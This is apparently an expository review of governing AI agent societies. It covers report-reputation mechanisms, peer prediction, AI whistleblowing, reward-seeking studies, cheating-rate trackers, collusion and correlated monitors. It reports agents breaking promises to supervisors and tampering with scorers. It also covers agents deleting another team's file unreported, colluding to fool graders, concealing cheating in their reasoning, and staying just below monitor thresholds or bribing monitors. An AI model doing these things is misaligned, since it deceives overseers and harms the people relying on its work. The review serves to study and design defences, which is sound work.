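| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 11 |

Backfire came first in five settings, all with prompts that encouraged agents to misuse reports. Backfire soon removes agents that lie constantly. But it also had the worst score of all, 0.72, in the chatbot environment with finetuned agents. Good agents sometimes filed reports that the verifier rejected, and Backfire removed them for it. EscRepVote never had the highest peak, but its worst result was better than any other mechanism's worst. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect would therefore have good reason to choose EscRepVote.

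EscRepVote also used less computation for checks than Checked in eight of the 12 settings. In the other four, it used 6 to 71 per cent more.

The scores don't show what share of violators a mechanism removed. One that removes 30 per cent of violators and 3 per cent of compliant agents scores 10, while one that removes 90 per cent of violators and 18 per cent of compliant agents scores 5. A platform that urgently needs to remove violators might prefer the second mechanism.

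Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. In a follow-up with half as many random seeds, Ye and Steinhardt varied EscRepVote's penalty factor. In one chatbot setting, the score was 3.13 with a factor of 3, 6.61 with a factor of 5, and 3.64 with a factor of 7. They attribute isolated peaks like this to variation between runs. EscRepVote's consistency across 12 settings is therefore stronger evidence than its exact score in any one of them.

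### Honest reporters over a longer run

Escalation also damages the reputations of honest agents. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, an agent's reputation eventually falls to zero if any constant share of its reports is false. They present this as protection against liars, but the proof applies equally to honest mistakes. The table below, calculated from the formulas rather than taken from the experiment, follows an honest agent that is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

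| Reports filed | RepVote | Fixed weight of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Soon after 100 reports, this agent can no longer trigger a check alone. After 1,000 reports, 950 of them correct, its reputation is about the same as that of the agent with three valid and three false reports. An agent that wants to stay influential would have to report less, and the platform would lose some of its most useful reporters. The error rate may also be higher than 5 per cent, because every true report that the verifier wrongly rejects counts against the agent.

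A platform could fix this by counting only each agent's latest 40 reports. The honest agent would then typically have two errors on record and a reputation of 0.80, however long it stayed, while an agent that lied half the time would have a reputation of only 0.03. But a patient liar could file three false reports in every 40 and stay above 0.67 indefinitely. Counting the latest 100 reports would limit the liar to five false reports in every 100, but it would leave the honest agent at about 0.68, low enough that one unlucky run of errors would silence it.

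The platform could also stop treating uncertain reports as false. The verifier gives a score of 0.5 when it can't tell whether a report is true, but only a score of 1 makes a report valid. Leaving uncertain reports out of the record would spare honest agents in borderline cases, though liars would then favor accusations that are hard to check. A stronger second verifier could review rejected reports before they affect anyone's reputation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this kind of two-stage check, temporary suspensions, and treating reports against direct rivals with more suspicion.

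Better handling of reports doesn't help if nobody files them. Ye and Steinhardt also propose that each agent be required to occasionally review a randomly chosen agent to stay on the platform. Since the reviewer doesn't choose its target, it has less chance to single out a rival. They also suggest small bonuses for reports that the verifier confirms.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

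Bonuses for confirmed reports only work if someone can confirm the reports. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards honest reports when nobody can check the truth. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, the method pays an agent according to how well its report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If the agents share background beliefs and what one sees is informative about what the other sees, an agent does best by reporting honestly as long as its peers do too.

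Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the idea to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. Their worked example is abstract, but its numbers fit two inspectors who examine the same product. Half of all products are sound, and neither inspector sees a fault. In the other half, exactly one inspector, chosen at random, sees a fault. An inspector that sees a fault therefore knows that the other doesn't. One that sees no fault puts a two-thirds chance on the other seeing none either. The scoring rule turns these beliefs into payments:

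| Inspector's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

An inspector that sees no fault expects a score of

2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9

if it is honest, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 if it invents a fault. An inspector that sees a fault expects 1 if it reports the fault and 7/9 if it hides it. In both cases, honesty is worth 2/9 more. The rule doesn't simply reward agreement, because reporting a fault scores highest when the other inspector reports none.

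The same rule can discourage false accusations if the payments are large enough. Suppose an inspector could gain 10 tokens by inventing a fault that removes a rival. The platform would have to multiply the scores by at least 45, since 45 × 2/9 = 10. An honest inspector would then receive 30 tokens per report on average. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unlimited. That is reasonable if a reward is a number in a training process, but not if a platform pays in money. They also assume that the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, and they describe the result as a benchmark.

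Agents that coordinate can defeat the rule. If both inspectors always report no fault, each scores 7/9, more than the 2/3 they would average by reporting honestly. Either could gain by breaking the agreement and reporting a fault, but copies of the same model might keep to it. In another arrangement, one inspector always reports a fault and scores 1, the other never does and scores 1/9, and neither could gain by switching. Their reports would then contain no information about the product.

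The inspectors also have to report at the same time. If one inspector read the other's report of no fault first, it would always score 1 by reporting a fault. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) keeps this requirement when it extends peer scoring to agents that interact repeatedly.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on language models that answered questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. A separate model, called the expert, estimated how likely one participant's answer was, with and without seeing another participant's answer. The second participant earned a higher score the more its answer improved the prediction. Retraining on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost when it was finetuned to deceive, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion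 parameters and the participants had 8 billion.

A weak expert often worked better than a strong one. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and so depends heavily on witnesses. Honest testimony helps such a juror a great deal, and deceptive testimony does more damage, so the gap between their scores widens. Judges that only rated the answers did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

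The method was less reliable when many participants lied. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when only one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Ye and Steinhardt made half their agents bad, so peer prediction could have rewarded liars in their environments. The scores also tracked accuracy much better in mathematics than in the humanities, and judging whether an advertisement is deceptive may be more like a humanities question.

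Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris thinks agents could check each other in practice because AI systems understand well what other AI systems can do. It also describes computer scientist Elad Hazan's proposal that models take turns as solvers and auditors. Solvers lose reward if they are caught cheating, and auditors lose reward if they miss a cheat. *Alignment as equilibrium design* describes a similar game, in which an auditor's flag triggers a slower but more accurate procedure, such as a debate or a human trial. Penalising auditors for missed violations penalises silence, which none of the five reporting mechanisms does, but it requires someone to discover the violations that auditors missed.

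### Whistleblowing by artificial agents

An agent may also find evidence of wrongdoing by the organisation that built or uses it. Reporting this is whistleblowing, which, unlike reporting a rival, usually breaks a duty of secrecy to protect others. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that artificial agents should sometimes be able to blow the whistle. Agents see much private information, and users often can't tell what a product does with their data. For example, a program that records users' privacy choices could detect that its maker collects data without consent. It could alert the company, then an auditor, and eventually the regulator.

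Slavkovik and colleagues reject what they call "random snitching", such as an agent that emails accusations to whomever it likes. In their proposed system, an agent reports its maker through an authorised channel, and the system checks several conditions:

- The agent had legitimate access to the information.
- It makes a serious allegation that the reliable evidence doesn't contradict.
- It started with the company's internal compliance office, unless the case was urgent enough to go straight to an auditor or regulator.

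If the report passes, the system replaces the agent's name with a pseudonym and opens an investigation. Only designated investigators can look up the real identity, and the system logs each lookup. If the company fails to act, the case can move up to an auditor or regulator.

A report that fails these checks counts as an unauthorised disclosure, for which the system can sanction the agent. As with Backfire, the system could sanction an honest agent that misread the evidence. Replacing the agent's name could also make it harder to track each reporter's reliability. Using the same pseudonym for all of an agent's reports would solve this, since the system could attach a reputation to that pseudonym.

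Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users separately, as exceptions to confidentiality, and favour very strong privacy protection in the home. They acknowledge that companies have little reason to build agents that can expose them, and that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract secrets.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes a narrower case for whistleblowing by agents that work inside AI companies. As these companies automate their research, employees may no longer see enough to notice misconduct. Suppose an agent improving a training system discovers that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the security alerts. Telling the user would only warn the culprit, so the agent should use an internal reporting channel. But if an agent finds that someone has removed three safety tests, it should first look for an innocent explanation, such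 as that better tests have replaced them.

Letting AI agents report their users' misconduct could make the agents harder to oversee. An agent that investigates its user may need a workspace and reasoning that the user can't see, and a misaligned agent could use both to scheme. *AIs as Whistleblowers* therefore recommends keeping both visible to the company's monitors. It also warns that agents could flood reviewers with false alarms, and that people could fabricate evidence to damage colleagues' careers.

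Developers currently tend to treat unprompted whistleblowing as a fault. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, describes it as unintended. It occurred only in test scenarios where an organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists "coaching whistleblowers" as an alignment failure alongside sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A developer can object to improvised disclosures and still want agents to report through an authorised channel.

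Rewards alone may not lead models to report the most serious misbehaviour. *Making deals with AIs* describes a cash bounty for models that reveal their own misalignment, and suggests that models could also report misalignment in other AI systems. *Do AI models want to be monitored* describes tests in which models with an optional reporting tool reported about 16 per cent of the misbehaviour that warranted a report. Requiring them to use the tool raised this to about 87 per cent. Rewarding them for using it produced 147 reports for every 100 that were warranted, but the increase came entirely from minor cases. The models almost never reported moderately serious misbehaviour, and they never reported the most serious cases.

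## When agents optimise for the measure

Models rewarded for using a reporting tool filed more reports, but the extra reports covered only minor misbehaviour. The researchers wanted reports of serious cases but rewarded the number of reports. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. In an agent society, sanctions depend on what the monitor detects, so agents that respond to sanctions learn to change what it detects. This may or may not reduce the harm that the designers wanted to prevent.

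An agent that knows a monitor's threshold can stay just below it. For example, the monitor that flags bulk copying at more than 30 database requests an hour would miss an agent that copies at 29 an hour, or almost 700 a day. The monitor's true positive rate of 84 per cent was measured on agents that were not trying to avoid it, so the operator can infer little from that rate about an agent that is.

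An agent can also move the harm to where nobody measures it. In the Cournot market, the collusion tier rose when firms specialised. If each firm instead made 27.5 units of each good, the tier would be 0, which would count as a success. Yet buyers would pay 72.5, compared with 63.3 in the competitive equilibrium and 70 under complete market division, and each firm would earn about 1,513, more than the competitive 1,444. The Oracle might have caught this, because it also looked for unusually similar outputs.

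Finally, agents can cooperate to produce a clean record. If two companies' agents review each other's code and approve every change without reading it, the log still shows that each one was reviewed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a real case of such cooperation, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another worked together on ways to fool a benchmark's automated scorer.

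### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained why an employer may do better with weak incentives when a job has several parts and only some are measurable. Suppose an agent handles refunds. It does *a* units of work on closing requests, which the platform counts, and *b* units on checking whether each refund is due, which nobody counts. Its training gives it an inclination to do both, equivalent to a reward of 12 per unit. The platform adds a payment of w per counted unit. The work costs the agent

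½a² + ½b² + ½ab

The last term means that doing more of one task makes the other more expensive, for example because both use the same computing budget. The agent does best when the cost of one more unit of each task equals the reward for it:

a + ½b = 12 + w

b + ½a = 12

If a counted unit is worth 3 to the platform and an uncounted unit is worth 9, higher pay has these effects:

| Payment per counted unit | Counted work | Uncounted work | Total value of the work |
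|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 96 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 90 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 84 |
| 9 | 20 | 2 | 78 |

The platform's statistics improve in every row while the value of the work falls, even before subtracting the payments.

Let p be the value of a counted unit of work, q the value of an uncounted unit, and k the strength of the competition between the tasks. Each extra counted unit displaces k uncounted units, so a payment raises the total value of the work only if p is greater than kq. In the example, p is 3, q is 9 and k is ½, so kq is 4.5 and the best payment is zero.

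When p is greater than kq, some payment helps, but it should still be smaller than p. The agent adds counted work until one more unit costs it w more than its own inclination is worth. That unit gives the platform p and displaces work worth kq. Taking the agent's costs into account, the gains therefore run out at

w = p − kq

If p is 9 and q is 12, the best payment is 3, a third of what a counted unit is worth. Errors in the count reduce it further if the agent's owner dislikes risk. Holmström and Milgrom's formula then becomes

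w = (p − kq) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (1 − k²))

where r is the owner's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the errors. With rσ² equal to 1, the best payment falls from 3 to about 1.7.

Likewise, a fine large enough to deter a measured violation may also draw effort away from valuable unmeasured work. One remedy is to give the two tasks to different agents with separate budgets, so that k is close to zero. The problem also disappears if an agent would never do the unmeasured work anyway. Strong incentives therefore do the most damage when agents would otherwise have done that work willingly.

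### Training on an audience's approval

The refund agent changes only how it divides its effort, but training a model on a measure can also change its inclinations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models with 8 billion parameters to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

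The trained models won between 50.1 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained versions. A separate model, GPT-4o, then compared the messages with the source material. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
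| Llama, sales | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, elections | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama, elections | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen, social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama, social media | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models, although the prompts told them to stay truthful. The measured task was to win the audience's choice, not to be accurate.

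The size of the effect is easy to overstate. The abstract reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, but that is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, and Llama's rate on the same task fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its win rate barely moved, so more deception did not always bring more success. The gains in persuasion seem to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

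### Training on a grader's approval

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

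Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to complete its coding task. The researchers compared an early and a late stage of OpenAI's o3 training run, with about 300 trials for each figure.

| Share of trials with a broken promise | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
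| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested conflicts over neutral preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, at four stages of training and on 14 coding evaluations. On average, versions of o3 from later stages followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model OpenAI released.

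Training that rewards cheating strengthens models' tendency to adopt the grader's preferred coding style. After training to exploit tests, the average shift toward that style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The 9 per cent figure is encouraging for enforcement in one respect, since the late version kept its promise almost every time it believed that honesty would score well. A model like this is easy to govern wherever the monitor checks the right thing. Højmark and colleagues worry that its good behaviour may lapse when the monitor is absent or wrong. Training agents on their profits minus their fines, as Pierucci and colleagues propose, could make their good behaviour depend on the monitor in the same way.

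### Why such traits spread in training

Training can strengthen a trait that the grader never rewards directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. If s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

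ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's answers match a hint from the user. Of those, 80 per cent are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each wrong answer by 0.85. The share of answers that match the hint then rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent, although the grader scored only correctness.

Soubki and colleagues ran a similar test on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved four-option arithmetic questions that came with a hint suggesting an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, and the equation closely predicted the change. A monitor that is usually right could similarly teach agents to defer to it even when it is wrong.

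Training might favour reward-seeking over narrower habits because a trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards is reinforced on every task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Developers often diversify training tasks to stop a model relying on a narrow shortcut, but this could encourage the broader habit of seeking reward.

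### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

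| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The large differences show that current training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. But even a low rate matters in a busy system. An agent that has 50 such opportunities a day and cheats on 0.8 per cent of them will cheat almost three times a week on average.

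Measured cheating rates also depend on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11 per cent and Grok 78 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it examined on cybersecurity tasks attempted to cheat. Its report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, finds no clear relationship between cheating and capability and suggests that training methods matter more. Operators can use such rankings to choose a model, but they need their own measurements to estimate how often it will cheat in their market.

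### Breaking up collusion

An agent can also game a measure with the help of others. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, classify the tools people use against cartels and propose a version of each for AI agents. The simplest is a sanction. In one simulation they review, pricing programs that had learned to collude did so far less often as the penalty for charging above the market average increased. A platform can also take away an agent's shared memory or communication channels, which both penalises the agent and makes further coordination harder.

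*Leniency* gives immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it had belonged to. Suppose two agents collude and each expects to gain 30, with a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 50. If both stay silent, each can expect to net 20. If only one reports, it loses the gains but pays no fine, and the other pays the fine. If both report, chance determines which was first and gets immunity.

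| | Other agent stays silent | Other agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20 | −50 |
| Report | 0 | −25 |

Immunity alone may not break up this pair. Silence is an equilibrium, and an agent gains by reporting only if it thinks the other is more than 44 per cent likely to report. Copies of one model might have good reason to expect silence from each other. A bounty of 25 for the first report would make reporting the better choice whatever the other agent does. With a bounty above 50, however, the pair could collude in order to have one report the other and share the profit. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns doing this. Agents might also make false reports. An agent that learned to collude without representing it as collusion may be unable to report it.

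Their review includes a design that avoids paying bounties in equilibrium. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. The promise removes the threat that holds the cartel together. If every agent then moves to the competitive price at once, the platform pays nothing.

Market design can make collusion harder to start. Sealed bids stop agents from signalling to each other during an auction, and delayed or aggregated data makes it harder to check whether a partner has kept a bargain. New entrants and a mix of different models also help. All of these measures have drawbacks. Agents that can't communicate can't coordinate on useful work either, and restricting information may leave potential whistleblowers with less evidence.

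Agents can collude with a monitor too. An agent facing a fine of 50 gains from bribing the monitor to stay silent if the bribe is less than 50. Raising the fine to 500 lets the agent offer a larger bribe and still gain. A monitor may also be lenient with an agent because they have the same owner, or miss its violations because they run on the same model. Idowu and colleagues recommend using monitors with no stake in the market and keeping control of the detection thresholds away from the team that tunes agents for performance. They also suggest rotating monitors, as regulators rotate staff, though each replacement needs testing before anyone can rely on it.

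### Telling collusion from cooperation

Suppose two delivery agents each stop serving a different half of a city. They may have shortened their routes and cut costs, or they may have ended competition and raised prices. The record of who delivers where is the same in both cases. Idowu and colleagues call this the *boundary problem*. To tell the cases apart, a monitor would need to compare customers' prices and service with what they would have been under competition. In a new kind of market, that baseline may be unavailable.

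Agents that raise prices at the same time may not have coordinated. Two copies of a model that see the same rise in fuel costs will probably both raise their prices. An auditor can cut off their communication and see whether their prices still move together. If they don't, the messages were probably causing the pattern. If they do, the agents could be responding separately to the same costs or coordinating through the prices themselves.

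Strict monitoring leads agents to avoid any joint work that might look suspicious, while lenient monitoring lets cartels operate. Operators can reduce both problems by basing severe sanctions on harm to outsiders and treating similar behaviour among agents only as a reason to investigate.

### What the countermeasures cost

Random audits can reward work that the measure leaves out. In the refund example, a payment of 6 per counted unit reduced the value of the work to 84. If audits also meant that each unit of checking earned an extra 6 on average, the agent would do 12 units of each task, and the work would be worth 144. But if the platform audits one request in 20, each unit of checking in an audited request must earn 120, so the owner's income depends heavily on luck. Someone also has to judge the quality of the checking, which is often why nobody measured it. AISI reviews transcripts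 by hand for all its published capability evaluations and warns that this delays results.

Audits work best on ordinary completed tasks, because models sometimes recognise a staged test and choose the answer they think the testers want. Højmark and colleagues give examples of this. Asking the agent can't replace an audit. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

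A *held-out measure* is one that the operator never uses in sanctions or training. Agents have no incentive to improve it directly, so the operator can use it to check whether the official measure still tracks the harm. In the Cournot market, the price that buyers paid could have served as a held-out measure. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. If the operator fines an agent because of a held-out measure, the measure becomes part of the rule, and agents face a penalty that they could not look up. The operator can avoid this by using the measure only to decide when the monitor needs replacing. Even then, the measure will gradually become less reliable if the operator keeps replacing monitors until the held-out score looks good.

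Held-out measures do not always find more violations. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat and found that hidden tests added very little to a good language-model judge. Hidden tests may be more useful after agents have adapted to the judge.

Several monitors are harder to game than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three monitors make independent errors, and each catches 70 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant actions.

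| Rule for flagging an action | Violations flagged | Compliant actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 70% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 97% | 14% |
| At least two of the three | 78% | 0.7% |

Requiring flags from two of the three monitors improves both rates, but it takes three times as many checks. The improvement disappears if the monitors share a blind spot, as three judges built on one model might. Agents that adapt will look for whatever all three miss, so the errors will probably become less independent over time.

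Periodically revising a monitor closes gaps that agents have already found. Lowering the database limit from 30 requests an hour to 25 would catch the agent that copies at 29, but it would also raise the false positive rate from 2 to 16 per cent. If the operator publishes the new limit, the agent can slow down to 24, but if the limit is secret, compliant agents cannot tell what the rule requires. Revision also makes changes in the number of flags harder to interpret, because they could come from the new limit or from new behaviour. Running the old and new monitors side by side for a few weeks would separate the two effects, but the operator would have to check everything twice.

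## Concentrated power and who checks the enforcer

An operator that sets thresholds, runs audits and replaces monitors has great power over the agents it governs. It decides which of them may trade, and their owners often can't check how it decides. A society can give this power to one body or divide it among several, and either choice can go wrong.

### The case for a single enforcer

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) considers how to keep order among AI agents. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought the cure for disorder was a single sovereign. Baronchelli disagrees, but a single sovereign has real advantages in a market of software agents.

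A single enforcer applies one reading of each rule. If two enforcers share a market and only one of them treats copying a competitor's price as collusion, the owner of a pricing agent can't tell whether the agent complies. Owners who can choose between enforcers will tend to choose the more lenient one.

Central enforcement also requires less monitoring. For 100 agents to watch each other fully, each would have to follow the other 99, for a total of 9,900 streams of behaviour, while a central monitor follows only 100. If every agent pays a fee for that monitor, none can leave others to pay for punishment, so second-order free-riding disappears. The monitor can also detect patterns that agents who see only part of the system would miss, such as two firms dividing a market. And when a fine is wrong, the fined agent's owner knows which body is responsible, and that body can't blame another one.

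### How a single enforcer fails

An enforcer that applies its rules consistently also repeats its mistakes. Suppose an update raises a central monitor's false positive rate from 1 to 20 per cent. In a market of 1,000 compliant agents, wrongful fines rise from 10 a round to 200. If ten enforcers each governed 100 agents and tried the update one at a time, the first would wrongly fine 20 agents, and the other nine could then reject the update.

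Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to weigh this kind of risk against efficiency. They measure one agent's power over another as the most it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for a single step. In one of their games, an agent can take an option worth 3, which its partner can reduce to 0, or a protected option worth 2. If each unit of the partner's power counts as a cost of λ, the protected option is better when

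3 − 3λ < 2

which means that λ is above one third. In this game, λ is equivalent to the chance that the partner turns hostile. A modest risk is therefore acceptable, but only because the agent can lose no more than 3. If a hostile partner could destroy 300, protection would be worth its price once the chance of hostility passed 1 in 300. A central enforcer can likewise be very reliable and still be too dangerous if enough depends on it.

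Whoever controls the enforcer can use it for their own benefit. A company that both runs a marketplace and sells in it could suspend a rival's agent during the busiest week of the year, or choose a threshold that its own agent always passes. If the company keeps the only copy of the logs, outsiders may be unable to tell the suspension from an ordinary sanction.

When there is only one enforcer, its critics are especially at risk of being wrongly punished. An agent that reports a fault in the enforcer's monitor may need that same monitor to confirm the report. If the monitor wrongly rejects it, a system that punishes rejected reports would punish the agent for a correct one. A monitor that has learned normal behaviour may also flag a useful experiment as a violation, such as when an agent finds a faster way to do its task. If no other enforcer permits the new method, nobody finds out whether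 it works. The agent's owner can appeal only to the body that made the mistake.

### Three monitors that fail together

Adding monitors seems an obvious protection against a faulty one. Suppose three monitors each miss 10 per cent of violations, and the controller acts when at least two of them flag an action. The majority misses a violation if exactly two monitors miss it or all three do. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

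3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw all three share, such as a kind of fraud that was absent from their training data. All three then fail together on 5 per cent of violations. On the other 95 per cent, each fails independently with probability q = 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. The majority misses

0.05 + 0.95 × (3q² × (1 − q) + q³) ≈ 0.058

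or about 5.8 per cent. Each monitor is as accurate as before, but the majority misses twice as many violations. The chance that all three stay silent about a violation rises even more, from 0.1 to 5 per cent. More monitors with the same flaw could never bring the majority's misses below 5 per cent.

Monitors built on the same model share its weights, so they also share its flaws, including gaps in what it learned. If an agent finds wording that deceives one monitor, the same wording will probably deceive the others. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

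A correlation can be turned into an *effective number* of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In the example with the shared flaw, ρ is about 0.47, so the three monitors are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Three real judges can be worth even less. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three judges from different companies were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

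| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three from different companies | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges with 92 per cent accuracy would reach about 98 per cent by majority vote. These three reached only 93.3 per cent, so using judges from different companies did not make them independent. On a second set of 300 cases about safety, their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, below their individual average of 71 per cent. Adding weaker models brought in different errors, but on the first set the three strong judges still did better than the full panel of eleven. The effective number measures how much independent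 evidence a panel provides, but it doesn't predict the panel's accuracy.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found the same problem in nine older models from seven developers, which classified how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, so an independent second opinion has to come from a different kind of check.

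### Agents in government roles

Experiments have also begun to test what language-model agents do with authority. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, and varied the model and the structure of government. The structure they labelled communist had a concentrated executive and a central planning authority, the socialist one had an elected parliament and a planning commission, and the federal one separated the executive, legislature and courts. These structures are stylised and don't represent real countries.

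A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 28,112 transcript segments for abuse of power. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model flagged at least one segment for any governance failure, for core corruption such as bribery or embezzlement, and for severe core corruption. Each cell covers 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Concentrated executive | Elected parliament with planning | Separated branches |
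|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 42 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
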